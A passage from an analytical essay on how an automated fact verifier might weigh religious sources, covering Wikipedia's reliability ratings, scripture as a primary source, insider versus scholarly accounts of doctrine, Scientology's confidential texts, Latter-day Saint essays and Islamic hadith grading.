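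| Source | Rating | Main reason in the note | Use that the note singles out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scriptural texts, such as the Bible and the Qur'an | Generally unreliable | Primary | Relevant quotations with attribution |
| CESNUR | Generally unreliable | Conflict of interest, and poor content | None |
| Catholic-Hierarchy.org | Generally unreliable | Self-published by a non-expert | None |
| Christian Broadcasting Network | No consensus | Partisan | Possibly Christian music and films |
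| The Christian Science Monitor | Generally reliable | None needed | News |
| China Daily | No consensus | Owned by the Chinese Communist Party | The position of the Chinese authorities |

Scripture has a low rating because it is a primary source. Under the note, editors should cite scholars, for example in religious studies, for anything that interprets or summarises a passage. A 2020 discussion did not settle whether editors may retell a scriptural story without citing anyone, as they may retell the plot of a novel. Nothing in the note casts doubt on scripture as evidence of its own wording, though a reader who sees only the words "generally unreliable" would not guess that.

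CESNUR, the Center for Studies on New Religions, is an Italian organisation that publishes the magazine Bitter Winter. In 2022 editors judged it an apologist for new religious movements, with conflicts of interest in its core subject. They also found its content itself unreliable, which probably affected the rating more, because editors accept other sources that have a stake in their subject. For example, they consider the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that campaigns against extremism, biased and opinionated, but rate it generally reliable on hate groups in the United States and ask only that writers attribute its views.

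The CESNUR rating also applies to a source that describes other people's religions, so CESNUR's faults are not evidence that a movement's own catechism is unreliable about what the movement teaches.

Catholic-Hierarchy.org, a database of bishops and dioceses, received its rating because its author is not an expert on the Church's hierarchy and no independent editor reviews the site. Those reasons are unrelated to Catholicism, and a railway enthusiast's database of stations could get the same rating. A diocese that names its bishop on its own website is a different case, because it is describing itself.

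The two Christian media companies show that religious ownership does not determine a rating. Editors advise caution with the Christian Broadcasting Network, an American evangelical broadcaster, on contentious topics. They have discussed The Christian Science Monitor 20 times and consider it generally reliable for news, even though its owner is the Church of Christ, Scientist, whose members practise healing through prayer. Editors base that rating on the newspaper's journalism, and it would not extend to a claim that prayer cures disease.

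Few newspapers have a larger stake in Chinese politics than China Daily, but editors cautiously accept it as a source for the position of the Chinese authorities and the party. They also warn against treating a detail as false because China Daily omits it. The same warning would apply to any verifier with a short list of approved sites.

Editors make similar exceptions for other political outlets. They consider the Russian state agency TASS generally unreliable for facts but reliable for quotations from the Kremlin. They can still cite Breitbart News, a blacklisted American site, as evidence of its own opinions. By the same reasoning, a church's official newspaper is a good source for the church's position, even if it is unreliable about the church's critics.

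China Daily still has a higher rating than scripture, although the permitted uses are similar. Part of the reason may be that few usable sources cover Chinese topics, which is why editors narrowly decided in 2021 not to deprecate the newspaper. Scholars have written a vast amount about the Bible and the Qur'an, so editors lose little by directing writers to the scholarship. If no academic has described a small community's rulings, the lack of other sources is a reason to allow the community's own publications.

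### The argument for discounting scripture

The case for citing scholars instead of scripture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The words of a scriptural passage often do not settle its meaning.
2. Readers without training often get the meaning wrong, and others cannot easily check their reading.
3. Scholars get it right more often and publish reasons that others can check.
4. Writers should therefore cite scholars instead of scripture.

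The Wikipedia editor Awilley defends the first premise in a draft guideline, arguing that scripture is hard to interpret and that different religions interpret the same text differently, as Jews and Christians do with the first five books of the Hebrew Bible. The premise is true of many passages but not all. For example, a reader can see without a commentary that Genesis describes rain falling for forty days and forty nights.

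Editors debated the second premise in May 2020 on the noticeboard where they discuss sources (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 327*, 2020). One editor, Ermenrich, argued that translation problems are usually small and that editors can discuss them when they arise. Ermenrich added that a strict rule would stop editors from summarising any book with more than one English translation. Someone replied that this was a straw man because the debate concerned only scripture.

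The reply was fair, since rival communities rarely base their laws on competing readings of a novel. Ermenrich was also right that a lay reader can retell a simple story accurately. In a verifier, a language model takes the lay reader's place, and even the best model in the results that *JaleesBench* cites made many mistakes on Islamic law. These mistakes are a good reason not to let a model derive rulings from verses, but a much weaker reason to stop it from finding a verse and comparing its wording.

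An editor called Guy supported the third premise by asking whether any verse of the Bible had been analysed by fewer than a hundred scholarly sources. Probably none has, but the scriptures of small or recent religions have attracted far less scholarship, some of it in languages that a verifier's search may not cover. If no scholar has discussed a passage, a strict version of the argument leaves the writer with no source to cite.

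Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too broad, because the premises concern what a text means and many claims are about its wording. The premises also support citing any competent interpreter, not only academic scholars. Jurists and church councils also interpret texts and publish their reasons.

To check a direct quotation, a verifier needs the passage, the translation's name and enough surrounding text to see who is speaking. Psalm 14, for example, contains the words "There is no God", but in the King James Version the sentence begins "The fool hath said in his heart". Any educated reader can do this check, so the argument for preferring secondary sources is no reason to replace the psalm with a study of it.

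The same applies to official documents. In June 2012, Wikipedia editors argued over two Vatican notices about Vassula Rydén, who says she receives messages from Jesus. In *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 126* (2012), one editor reasoned that if the Vatican's newspaper or its official gazette had printed the notices, those publications were reliable sources for the texts. Because both publications belong to the Vatican, a filter against self-published or partisan sources could exclude them and leave the verifier with other people's descriptions of the notices.

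Qur'an 5:6 instructs believers preparing for prayer to wash their faces and arms and wipe their heads, and then mentions the feet. Sunni jurists generally interpret the verse as requiring the feet to be washed, while Twelver jurists interpret it as requiring them to be wiped. The Arabic word for "your feet" has two accepted readings with different vowels, and both sides defend their practice partly on grammatical grounds. English translators have to choose between the two interpretations, so even an exact quotation from a translation may favour one side.

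The argument succeeds here because the verse alone cannot establish that Islam requires Muslims to wash their feet before prayer, and a model that picked one translation would inadvertently favor one side of a legal dispute. But the right interpreter depends on the claim. A historian of early Islam can discuss what the verse probably meant to its first audience. For "Twelver law requires worshippers to wipe their feet", the evidence is a Twelver legal manual or a jurist's ruling, whether or not the historian finds the Twelver reading convincing.

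A fatwa by Ali al-Sistani on wiping the feet is an interpretation based on the Quranic verse and on reports about the Prophet and the imams. It is a secondary source for claims about what the verse means, where it presents one view among several, and a primary source for claims about what al-Sistani requires. Wikipedia's no original research policy allows a source to be primary for one statement and secondary for another. Its example is a military historian's book about the Second World War, which is a secondary source on the war but a primary source on the historian's own service in it.

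A filter that permanently labels sistani.org "primary" therefore misapplies the policy. It also starts a regress, because if a fatwa needs an article to interpret it, readers could misunderstand that article too, and someone would have to interpret it in turn. The policy sensibly stops the regress by making the test whether an educated reader could check the statement without specialist knowledge.

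Only some fatwas pass that test. "It is permissible to combine the two prayers" is plain enough, but an answer that calls an act forbidden "as an obligatory precaution" is not, because the phrase has a technical meaning in Twelver law. It means that the jurist has not given a definite ruling and that followers may turn to the next most qualified jurist on that question. A model that read the phrase as an ordinary prohibition would overstate the ruling, so the verifier needs a guide to the jurist's terminology in such cases.

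### The failed proposal to accept canonical texts

Some editors wanted Wikipedia to give religious texts a clearer role. Wikipedia's failed proposal on religion would have let editors cite "official or canonized sources" for what a religion believes, along with the writings of its leaders and other prominent figures.

The proposal received its "failed" notice in August 2012, but it dates back to at least 23 February 2009, when a message in *WikiProject Religion/Archive 4*, a discussion page for editors who work on religion, invited comments on it. According to the notice, editors had not reached consensus within a reasonable time. The notice does not give any other reason or record a separate decision on the sentence about canonical texts.

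The rest of the proposal helps explain why it failed. Its supporters wanted religious articles to "fall outside of the strict guidelines of verifiability", which is one of Wikipedia's core policies, and they wanted the rules on fringe views applied more loosely. They compared a religious article to one about Luke Skywalker, which may describe his life as though he were real while acknowledging that he is fictional. Several parts were unfinished and still carried requests for expansion. An editor could easily have accepted the sentence on canonical texts and opposed the rest.

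The proposal's strongest point was its distinction between a belief and the fact that a religion holds it. It treated the second as a fact that reliable sources can establish. This is the same as the distinction between a bare claim and an attributed claim. Another passage undermined it by suggesting that one qualifying statement per section was enough. A verifier that split such a section into separate claims could easily lose the attribution.

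The sentence on canonical texts was also flawed because a "prominent" member of a religion may have no authority to state its doctrine. Many prominent Catholics reject the teaching on contraception, so their writings are evidence of dissent, not of what the Church teaches. It would have been safer to cover only texts and people that the religion authorises to speak for it.

World Religion News' *Wikipedia UnReliable Sources* calls the failure "truly unfortunate" and argues that outsiders can now interpret a religion's beliefs freely, while people who know its scripture cannot correct them by quoting it. This article and the site's *Wikipedia and Religion* belong to a series against Wikipedia's source rules. The article invites readers to send in examples of biased coverage. It does not name the site's publisher, so readers cannot tell what stake the publisher has.

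World Religion News bases its complaint on a count of citations. It found none to the Book of Mormon in Wikipedia's article on Mormonism, and 17 to the Qur'an among the 348 citations (about 5%) in the article on the Qur'an. The Qur'an citations show that editors do cite scripture, as the source list allows. An article that rarely cites scripture can also be accurate, since the scholars it cites may have reported the beliefs correctly. A better test would compare each sentence about what Mormons believe with the church's own texts. The complaint would be strong if many of those sentences were wrong.

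Bahaipedia, a wiki about the Bahá'í Faith, follows a rule much like the one that failed on Wikipedia and counts official publications among its reliable sources on Bahá'í topics. This is reasonable for doctrine, but for articles about living people the wiki accepts only material that Bahá'í institutions have produced or approved. In an article about a prominent critic of the faith, that restriction would exclude the critic's own memoir and every independent newspaper. It gives insiders too much weight on a subject where their conflict of interest matters, although Wikipedia's ratings can undervalue them as sources on their own teaching.

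### Ratings without their notes

Much of the guidance on which claims a source can support is in the notes to Wikipedia's source list, and these are easily lost when someone copies the list. Similar qualifications can also disappear when the rules themselves are restated. Capipedia's *Template:Religious text primary/doc* copies the documentation for a warning that editors attach to articles that use religious texts uncritically. It states without qualification that primary sources do not meet Wikipedia's requirements for reliable sources, although the policy it refers to permits them when used with care.

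Researchers who need data for a computer program remove more. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, trained a classifier to predict whether a web domain is reliable. They took their correct answers from the source list as of 30 March 2023, when it covered 184 generally reliable domains, 137 with no consensus, 178 generally unreliable, 125 deprecated and 569 blacklisted. To get two classes, they used the 184 as positive examples, dropped the 137 and merged the rest:

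178 + 125 + 569 = 872 unreliable domains

About a fifth of the domains in this class are only "generally" unreliable. Sites that editors allow for certain purposes get the same training label as sites they block for persistent abuse. Dropping the no-consensus domains removes the category that contains China Daily, whose note has the most detailed advice on which claims the source can support.

The merger does less direct harm to religious sources than these figures might suggest. The scripture entry has no web domain, so it could not enter a dataset of domains. CESNUR almost certainly entered the negative class, because editors ruled on it in 2022 and its entry lists three domains. Catholic-Hierarchy.org is less certain to have entered it, since editors last discussed the site in 2025 and may have added it after the snapshot. Scripture's rating would do more harm if a developer gave a language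 model the names and ratings as plain text, because its input would describe the Bible and the Qur'an as generally unreliable.

What the classifier learns also creates an indirect risk. D'Ignazi and colleagues gave it 52 measures of how editors treat a domain, such as how many articles cite it, how long the citations last and who removes them, but no website content. In English articles on climate change, a domain looked less reliable if the editors removing it tended to be registered rather than anonymous, and more reliable if citations to it lasted a long time.

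These are sensible signals for spam and hoaxes. But when an editor replaces a link to a seminary's website with a scholarly book because the policy prefers secondary sources, the edit looks much the same in the record as the deletion of a fabricated story. The classifier could learn to label the seminary's site unreliable even if every editor who removed it thought it described the seminary's teaching accurately.

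The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, is about 0.80 for English and other large editions of Wikipedia and 0.65 for medium-sized ones. The researchers want to help editors in smaller editions, which often have no source list, and they found that adapting a model from a larger edition can improve results there. This is useful for finding propaganda, but it could also spread English-speaking editors' habits to languages in which many religious authorities publish. None of the five topics tested was religion, so there is no evidence of how often the classifier would misjudge religious authorities' sites.

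An earlier study kept more of the distinctions. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, measured what they call reference risk:

reference risk = citations to deprecated or blacklisted sources / all citations

They treated the other three ratings as dependent on context and did not count generally unreliable sources as risky. Only 54 of the 356 sources in their version of the list, from September 2021, were deprecated or blacklisted. On this measure, the risk stayed below 1% throughout the decade to 2020.

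The choice of categories can greatly change the result for a single article. Suppose an article on a new religious movement has 20 citations: three to CESNUR, one to Breitbart News and 16 to newspapers and academic books. Its reference risk is 1/20, or 5%. With the merged class that D'Ignazi and colleagues used, the share of unreliable citations would be 4/20, or 20%.

The narrower measure is fairer to sources with a limited use, though it still ignores exceptions in some notes. Baigutanova and colleagues describe deprecated and blacklisted sources as ones that editors should not use in any context, but the notes on The Sun and Breitbart News allow some uses. A citation to Breitbart for Breitbart's own opinion would therefore count as a risk even though editors permit it.

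*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) keeps the ratings separate when comparing Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopaedia that Elon Musk launched on 27 October 2025. The study collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all that existed, and checked the citations against the source list.

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
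| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the organisation behind Wikipedia, and states that the study was independent of it. This connection is the kind of stake that the "partisan" label describes, and the remedy is to compare the results with another account. The researchers did this with a separate set of domain scores, which combines ratings from several groups of experts, and found the same pattern. Higher-quality domains receive 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never does. The general finding that Grokipedia's sourcing is weaker is therefore well supported.

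The study is much less informative about religion. More than half of Grokipedia's articles are openly adapted from Wikipedia, but most of those on philosophy and religion are not. Across Grokipedia, the independent articles' sources differ most from Wikipedia's, and these articles are 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite a generally unreliable source. In an article on a small religious movement, such a citation might support a false historical claim or document the movement's own creed, and the study's categories do not separate the two.

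Triedman and Mantzarlis call the ratings incomplete and use them only as rough proxies for what Wikipedia's editors prefer. The version of the list they used covers 880 domains, and most citations in both encyclopaedias go to sites with no rating. A Grokipedia article that relied entirely on unrated fatwa services would add nothing to the shares of reliable, unreliable or blacklisted citations, whether it reported the rulings correctly or invented them.

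## Whether insiders or outside scholars are better evidence of doctrine

Wikipedia's editors prefer a scholar's interpretation of scripture to a quotation from it, but scholars of religion have long disagreed about how much weight to give believers' accounts of their own religion. Some argue that a description of a religion fails if its followers cannot recognise it. Others reply that followers' descriptions are part of what scholars have to explain. Neither position is a rule about who can report a doctrine.

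### Smith's case for the believer

The Canadian scholar of Islam Wilfred Cantwell Smith, in *Comparative Religion* (1959), proposed that a description of a religion is valid only if its own followers can accept it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A religion, in the sense that matters here, is the faith in people's hearts.
2. No one can observe faith directly, so outsiders have to infer it from what believers say, make and do.
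3. Believers are the best judges of whether an inference about their own faith is right.
4. An account that they cannot recognise therefore describes something other than their faith.

The argument depends on the narrow meaning of "religion" in the first premise. Smith counts doctrines among the "externals" of religion, along with symbols, institutions and practices, and he accepts that outsiders can discover facts about externals that believers don't know or won't accept. Under his rule, Twelver worshippers could reject an account of what prayer means to them, but not the claim that Twelver jurists permit combining the noon and afternoon prayers. The jurists' rulings can settle that claim even if many worshippers have never read them.

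Smith also held that believers can speak with authority only about the present, and with final authority only for themselves. Their approval doesn't make a statement true, because a writer can win it by flattering them. An outsider may explain a faith better than its followers do. Smith reported that some Muslims privately thought Kenneth Cragg, a Christian cleric, had explained Islam to Christians more effectively than any modern Muslim had.

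Smith wanted scholars to meet academic standards, check their accounts with believers, and check believers' explanations against texts. He thought a doctoral thesis comparing living religions should have to satisfy examiners from each of them. A filter that removed either insiders or outside scholars would make these checks impossible.

### Lincoln and McCutcheon on self-description

In *Theses on Method*, Bruce Lincoln (1996), a historian of religions at the University of Chicago, argues that religious speakers claim eternal authority, while historians treat their words as the work of human beings with interests. He therefore wants scholars to ask who is speaking, to whom, and who gains if the audience is persuaded. Often the speakers are a group's most powerful members, and outsiders mistake their views for everyone's. Lincoln's example is defining Hinduism through texts written by Brahmins,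 the priestly caste. He concludes that scholars who let the people they study define the terms in which they are understood have stopped doing scholarship.

This is a good argument against inferring a whole community's beliefs from its leaders' teaching, but it doesn't show that leaders misreport what they teach. In the Religious Studies Project's podcast *The Insider/Outsider Problem* (2022), Lincoln says that believers' testimony is evidence but deserves no particular privilege, and that believers don't need scholars to relay what they believe. A verifier checking an attributed claim mostly has to relay beliefs accurately, so not all of Lincoln's demands on scholars apply to it.

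Russell McCutcheon, in *More Than a Shapeless Beast*, makes a related argument about explanation:

1. People learn from their society the concepts they use to describe their religion.
2. Their descriptions serve social purposes, such as making local customs seem natural or eternal.
3. Scholars should explain why people describe the world as they do, as well as recording the descriptions.
4. Following a religion gives no privileged insight into how scholars should study those descriptions.
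5. Believers' descriptions are therefore data, and they don't limit what an explanation may conclude.

In *Theorizing at the Margins*, McCutcheon (2000) applies this reasoning to Memorial Day in the United States. Participants describe the holiday as honouring people who died for freedom and democracy. He accepts that they mean it, but argues that the ceremonies make wars fought for private interests look like sacrifices for the public good. Someone could reject his explanation and still agree with him about what participants say.

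In this literature, calling believers' statements "data" is no reason to discard them. A scholar who wants to explain why Twelver jurists permit combined prayers must first establish that they do. McCrary (2015), in *Data and Conversation Partners in American Religious Studies*, likens the people scholars study to primary sources and the people they converse with to secondary sources. A filter that removed everyone being studied would leave scholars with much less to discuss.

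Scholars can also give their own categories too much authority. Steven Ramey, another guest on the podcast, recalls that a peer reviewer of his work on Sindhi Hindus suggested that people who call themselves Hindu might be wrong about what they are. The reviewer relied on a particular definition of Hinduism and of its separation from Sikhism. That definition may be useful for classifying communities, but it can't refute a claim about what these people call themselves.

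### Scientology's upper levels

The strongest reason to look beyond insiders is that some religions keep teachings secret. The Church of Scientology reserves its most advanced material for members who reach its "Operating Thetan" (OT) levels through paid counselling. Urban (2017), in *The Third Wall of Fire*, puts the minimum cost of reaching OT VIII, the highest level so far released, at $350,000 to $400,000.

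The Church of Scientology's *Why Does the Church Have Confidential Scriptures?* says that most of the church's scripture is public, but that a very small part is only for members who have completed earlier levels, because reading it too soon could impede their spiritual development. A verifier can therefore confirm from an inside source that secret teachings exist, but not what they are.

The best-known text, for OT III, describes an evil emperor called Xenu and a disaster 75 million years ago. Few church spokespeople will discuss it. When an ABC interviewer kept asking about Xenu in 2009, the spokesman Tommy Davis removed his microphone and walked off the set. But a 1977 advertisement for OT III in the church's magazine *Advance!* referred to a catastrophe 75 million years ago. The church's older publications can therefore confirm part of a story that its current spokespeople avoid.

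Most of the detail reached the public through lawsuits. In 1985, in a case brought by former member Larry Wollersheim, a Los Angeles judge ordered the release of OT texts. About 1,500 Scientologists crowded into the court buildings and swamped the clerks with photocopying requests to keep anyone else from getting the documents, but the Los Angeles Times still obtained copies. The church later sued another former member, Steven Fishman, who filed 69 pages of its material in his defence. According to Kamerzel's case summary of *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma*, the court declined to seal them.

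Fishman had a fraud conviction and was fighting a libel suit from the church, so a cautious reader would not rely on his word alone. The church's response is better evidence. According to Urban, the church first claimed rights to all of the Fishman material, then excluded the OT VIII text, which it called a forgery. It had good reason to disown any embarrassing text that wasn't its own, so its continued claim to the rest strongly suggests those texts are genuine.

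The authenticity of the OT VIII text is much less certain. The Fishman version, written in Hubbard's name, describes a mission to prevent the Second Coming of Jesus. A version on WikiLeaks is completely different. George Witek, a former member who says he received the Fishman version in 1988, asked other people who had reached the level about it. About half said it was real and half said it was fake. Urban considers it difficult, if not impossible, to determine which group is right.

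| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Church of Scientology reserves some scripture for advanced members | The church's public explanation | Supported |
| The OT III text includes the story of Xenu | Texts from court files to which the church claimed rights | Supported |
| OT VIII teaches that Hubbard's mission was to prevent the Second Coming | One text of disputed authenticity | Unsupported |
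| Most Scientologists believe the story of Xenu | No survey; Urban says that most know and care little about the OT material | Unsupported |

The church had both religious and worldly reasons for secrecy, and both appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's opinion in *RTC vs Lerma et. al* (1995). The Religious Technology Center, the church body that protects its texts, had sued a former member and The Washington Post. The centre argued that confidentiality was a fundamental tenet of the religion and that publication could deter new members by exposing the church to ridicule. The judge refused to stop the newspaper from quoting the texts and concluded that the centre's main motive for suing was to stifle criticism.

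The centre had more success against the former member, Arnaldo Lerma. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Posting of Scientology document on the Internet not "fair use"* (1996), the court ruled that he had infringed copyright by posting an entire document online with almost no comment. A judgment against someone for copying a text can therefore be better evidence of who wrote it than anything on the author's website. A filter that accepts only official religious pages, or only academic journals, would miss such a judgment.

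### Latter-day Saint essays on race and polygamy

A church can also be a poor guide to what it used to teach. Between 2013 and 2015, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest Mormon church, published a series of Gospel Topics essays on difficult parts of its history and doctrine. One of them, "Race and the Priesthood", covers its refusal to ordain men of black African descent, a policy that lasted from the mid-nineteenth century until 1978. In it, the church disavows past theories that black skin is a sign of a curse or of wrongdoing in a life before birth.

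The word "theories" understates how official one of these explanations had been. In 1949 the First Presidency, the church's highest governing body, called the ban a direct commandment from God and linked it to the conduct of spirits before birth. The essay is excellent evidence that the church now rejects that explanation, but it is not evidence against the claim that church leaders once taught it.

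A verifier could easily make this mistake by shortening "in 1949 the church's leaders linked the ban to conduct before birth" to "the church links the ban to conduct before birth", which would make the essay appear to contradict the claim. The verifier needs to keep the date and look for evidence from that period. Smith's limit on believers' authority applies here because today's members speak for the church's present faith and may know little about what it taught in 1949. But the 1949 statement is also an inside source, and historians are useful partly because they know that such documents exist.

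The essays also contain admissions that a church would have little reason to invent. In the one on early polygamy, the church acknowledges that its founder took many wives, the youngest aged 14. Historians had written about these marriages long before the essay appeared, so a filter that required official confirmation would have excluded the information for years. But excluding official sources once the church had confirmed the marriages would have removed some of the most persuasive evidence available.

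### When outsiders rely on opponents

Some outside writers have a large stake in how readers see a religion. Apologetics Index's *Scientology's Scriptures*, for example, is part of a Christian website about "cults" that labels the Church of Scientology a hate group. Outsiders can also be too sympathetic, which is how Wikipedia's editors judged CESNUR's attitude towards new religious movements. In either case, a verifier should check the documents the writer cites.

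Those documents may come from one side. For centuries, scholars learned about the early Christian groups now called Gnostics mainly from church writers who condemned them, such as the second-century bishop Irenaeus of Lyon. Few of the groups' own writings were available until 1945, when villagers near Nag Hammadi in Egypt found a large collection of ancient manuscripts, many of them Gnostic. A reference book from 1910 could be independent of any living Gnostic group and still describe the ancient Gnostics as their opponents saw them.

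The manuscripts confirmed parts of the hostile accounts. Irenaeus had summarised one myth closely enough for scholars to recognise it in the Apocryphon of John. But the collection gives little support to his accusations of sexual licence, and many of its texts favour self-denial. Opponents may therefore report a doctrine accurately and still be unreliable about its followers' morals.

Several reference works that repeat Irenaeus amount to one source. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can override a language model's preference for a more credible source. A verifier should therefore check whether outsiders who agree all rely on the same hostile writer before treating their agreement as corroboration. If they do, a single text from the group itself adds more evidence than another encyclopaedia.

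Outside scholarship can cause resentment even when it doesn't rely on a religion's opponents. Smith thought Muslim complaints about the *Encyclopaedia of Islam*, a major work of European scholarship, came partly from people who felt excluded from a conversation about their own affairs. The protests led the editors to recognise that they were writing for the scholarly tradition of Western Europe as well as from within it. When Muslims object to an entry's account of what they teach, an editor should check it against Muslim sources, although resentment doesn't prove that the entry is wrong.

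### Theologians at seminaries

An academic theologian who teaches at a seminary is both an insider and a scholar. McCutcheon approvingly cites the view of Jonathan Z. Smith, another scholar of religion, that theologians are simply data for scholars of religion. A writer for the Catholic magazine Commonweal quotes an article that compares the religion researcher's relation to the theologian with a biologist's relation to a frog in her lab, and warns readers that it may anger them.

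Cooey (2011), in *Fiddling While Rome Burns*, defends academic theology as a legitimate part of the study of religion and argues that theologians advance knowledge of religion as other scholars do. *Can One Be a Critical Caretaker?* attacks McCutcheon's wider division between "critics" and "caretakers" of religion and argues that a scholar can be both.

A filter can treat a theologian's reports of doctrine differently from arguments for changing it, so it doesn't have to settle this dispute. Suppose a Lutheran seminary professor writes that the Augsburg Confession, a founding Lutheran document of 1530, teaches infant baptism. Any reader can check this against the document, and the professor's training helps in interpreting its technical terms. If the professor then argues that Lutherans should change the practice, the argument is evidence of the professor's opinion, not of Lutheran teaching.

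A source's employer still matters for some claims. A seminary may require its staff to accept a statement of faith, which could discourage them from writing that the church had changed a doctrine it calls unchanging. A historian without that obligation would be a useful second source on whether the doctrine had changed. But excluding a seminary professor as a source for the wording of the Augsburg Confession would be excessive.

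Smith recalled how his colleagues reacted when they learned that a professor of comparative religion was a Unitarian, a member of a liberal Christian tradition. Some thought the professor would be less prejudiced than a more orthodox Christian. Others doubted that someone who had missed the point of their own religion could see the point of anyone else's. Both groups judged the professor's work by the professor's affiliation, much as fact-checking systems use domain ratings to judge an article by its publisher.

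Former members such as Witek are also hard to classify. They have first-hand knowledge, but it may be out of date, and they may have quarrelled with the group. The synopsis at Blackwell's for a later collection of essays calls the distinction between insiders and outsiders "unduly simplistic" and describes a range of stakeholders whose testimony needs evaluation.

### The argument from conflict of interest

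Developers who distrust religious publishers can argue that a filter should exclude a religious body's own publications. The body benefits when readers think well of it, so it has a motive to omit or soften damaging material, and readers often can't detect the omission from those publications alone.

The premises are true, but the conclusion is too broad. They give good reason to distrust a religious body's silence on awkward subjects, but much less reason to doubt its plain statements of public doctrine, because a body that wants people to follow a teaching has to tell them what it is. A conflict of interest can even make a statement more credible, as when the Latter-day Saints confirm a marriage that embarrasses them.

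Outsiders can also have a stake in how a group's doctrine is described. Opponents want to discredit the group, former members may be suing it, and scholars have theories to defend. Lincoln himself wants scholars to be examined as critically as anyone else.

When a source has a conflict of interest, the verifier should add an independent one. *Humanae Vitae* is strong evidence of Catholic teaching on contraception by itself, but for a secret Scientology text or an abandoned Latter-day Saint teaching, the verifier should also look for court records, older documents and historians' work. If an official page doesn't mention a teaching, the verifier should not treat that as a denial, because how much the omission matters depends on how likely the page would be to mention the teaching. If insiders disagree, the verifier has to consider who has authority to speak for the tradition.

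The best reply is that good scholars already read the official documents, compare them with other evidence and correct for omissions, so a verifier that reads the scholars' work gets the insiders' evidence with the corrections included. If it reads only four passages per claim, each official page it adds may displace a better one. It may also take the outside sources to show that a teaching is secret or embarrassing, so a verifier can't reliably determine beforehand when to look for them.

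This reply is strong for large, well-studied traditions. A good history of the Latter-day Saint priesthood ban would cite both the 1949 statement and the 2013 essay, so a verifier that read it would lose little without the church's website. The reply is much weaker for a small community that no scholar has studied or a ruling that a jurist issued last week. It also depends on scholarship replacing the excluded insider sources, but an ordinary web search may instead return newspapers, general guides and opponents' pages.

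A developer can deal with the practical objections without excluding anyone. If there is room for four passages, the system can reserve one for an inside source and one for an independent source, then fill the other two by relevance. It can search for both kinds on every doctrinal claim, so the developer doesn't have to guess which teachings are embarrassing. This requires some extra searching, and for many public doctrines the independent source will only confirm the official one. The system also can't find a secret that no member, court or scholar has disclosed.

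## How religious traditions rank their own authorities

A verifier that includes a source from inside a religious tradition still has to choose among insiders, who often disagree. Most traditions have their own rules for this. For more than a thousand years, Muslim scholars have graded the people who passed on reports about Muhammad, and Catholic officials specify how much assent each kind of teaching requires. Unlike domain ratings, which apply to publishers, these rules apply to a statement, the person who made it and the capacity in which that person spoke.

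A verifier can use a tradition's ranking of its authorities without endorsing it. Many historians doubt reports about Muhammad that Muslim hadith critics accepted, but the grade those critics gave a report is still the evidence for checking the claim "Sunni scholars regard this report as sound".

### Hadith grading

A hadith is a report of something that Muhammad said, did or silently approved. It consists of a text and a chain of transmitters, each of whom names the person they heard it from. In the classical Sunni method, critics call a report *sahih*, or sound, if it meets five conditions:

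1. Each transmitter received the report from the one before, so the chain has no gaps.
2. Every transmitter was honest and observant.
3. Every transmitter was accurate, whether from memory or from written notes.
4. The report does not conflict with a version from more reliable people.
5. It has no hidden defect, such as a companion's words that someone later attributed to Muhammad.

Hadith critics grade a report *hasan*, or good, if a transmitter was slightly less accurate than the highest grade requires, and jurists can still base law on it. Weak reports and forgeries rank below that.

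Hadith critics rate a chain of transmitters no higher than its weakest member. Suppose a critic would give five of a chain's six transmitters 9 out of 10 and the sixth, a known liar, 1. DREAM's method for scoring a list of websites would average these to about 7.7. A hadith critic would reject the report, because the later transmitters received it through the liar. Averaging is reasonable for websites that gathered their information independently, but pages that copy one another are closer to a chain. A second, independent chain can raise a mildly weak report to "good", but not if the weakness is that a transmitter lied.

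Hadith critics also rated people by subject. Most printed Qur'ans today follow the reading that Hafs ibn Sulayman, an eighth-century reciter in Kufa, passed on from his teacher. Yet the critics judged him so unreliable in hadith that they abandoned his reports. They saw no contradiction, because he had devoted his life to recitation and was careless with hadith. A single credibility score for Hafs would be wrong for one of the two subjects.

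Sunnis and Twelver Shia use different hadith collections. Sunnis rank the ninth-century collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj highest, and four others complete the "six books". Twelvers have four main collections of their own, which include sayings of the imams, the line of leaders they regard as Muhammad's rightful successors. Twelver scholars also grade reports by the transmitters' allegiance. A report normally counts as sound only if every transmitter was a Twelver, and one with a trustworthy outsider in the chain is graded "dependable" instead. Later Twelver critics classed more than half of the roughly 16,000 reports in *al-Kafi*, the most respected of the four collections, as weak. A quotation from *al-Kafi* is therefore poor evidence of Twelver teaching unless the verifier knows how Twelver scholars have graded it.

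A hadith graded as sound does not by itself establish a legal rule. Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj's collection contains a report that Muhammad combined the noon and afternoon prayers in Medina without danger or rain. It appears to support the Twelver rule, and Twelvers often cite it in debates with Sunnis. But al-Tirmidhi, who compiled another of the six books, said it was one of only two reports in his book that no scholar acted on. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi replied that some scholars had acted on it, allowing people to combine prayers if they had a need and did not make a habit of it. A verifier that found the report on a Sunni website could easily mark as true the claim that Sunni law permits combining prayers without an excuse, though most Sunni jurists forbid it. The verifier needs each hadith's collection and grade, the name and tradition of the grader, and a separate source for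 the law.

### Views within and between schools of law

Each school of Islamic law has centuries of recorded disagreement, and its jurists have conventions for deciding which view is authoritative. Al-Shafi'i, namesake of the Shafi'i school, revised many of his opinions after he moved to Egypt, and later jurists usually follow the revised ones. For questions that remained open, Shafi'i jurists came to rely above all on two sixteenth-century scholars, Ibn Hajar al-Haytami and al-Ramli. Where the two agree, their position is normally the school's "relied-upon" view. Where they differ, jurists in Egypt have tended to follow al-Ramli, while those in southern Yemen have tended to follow Ibn Hajar.

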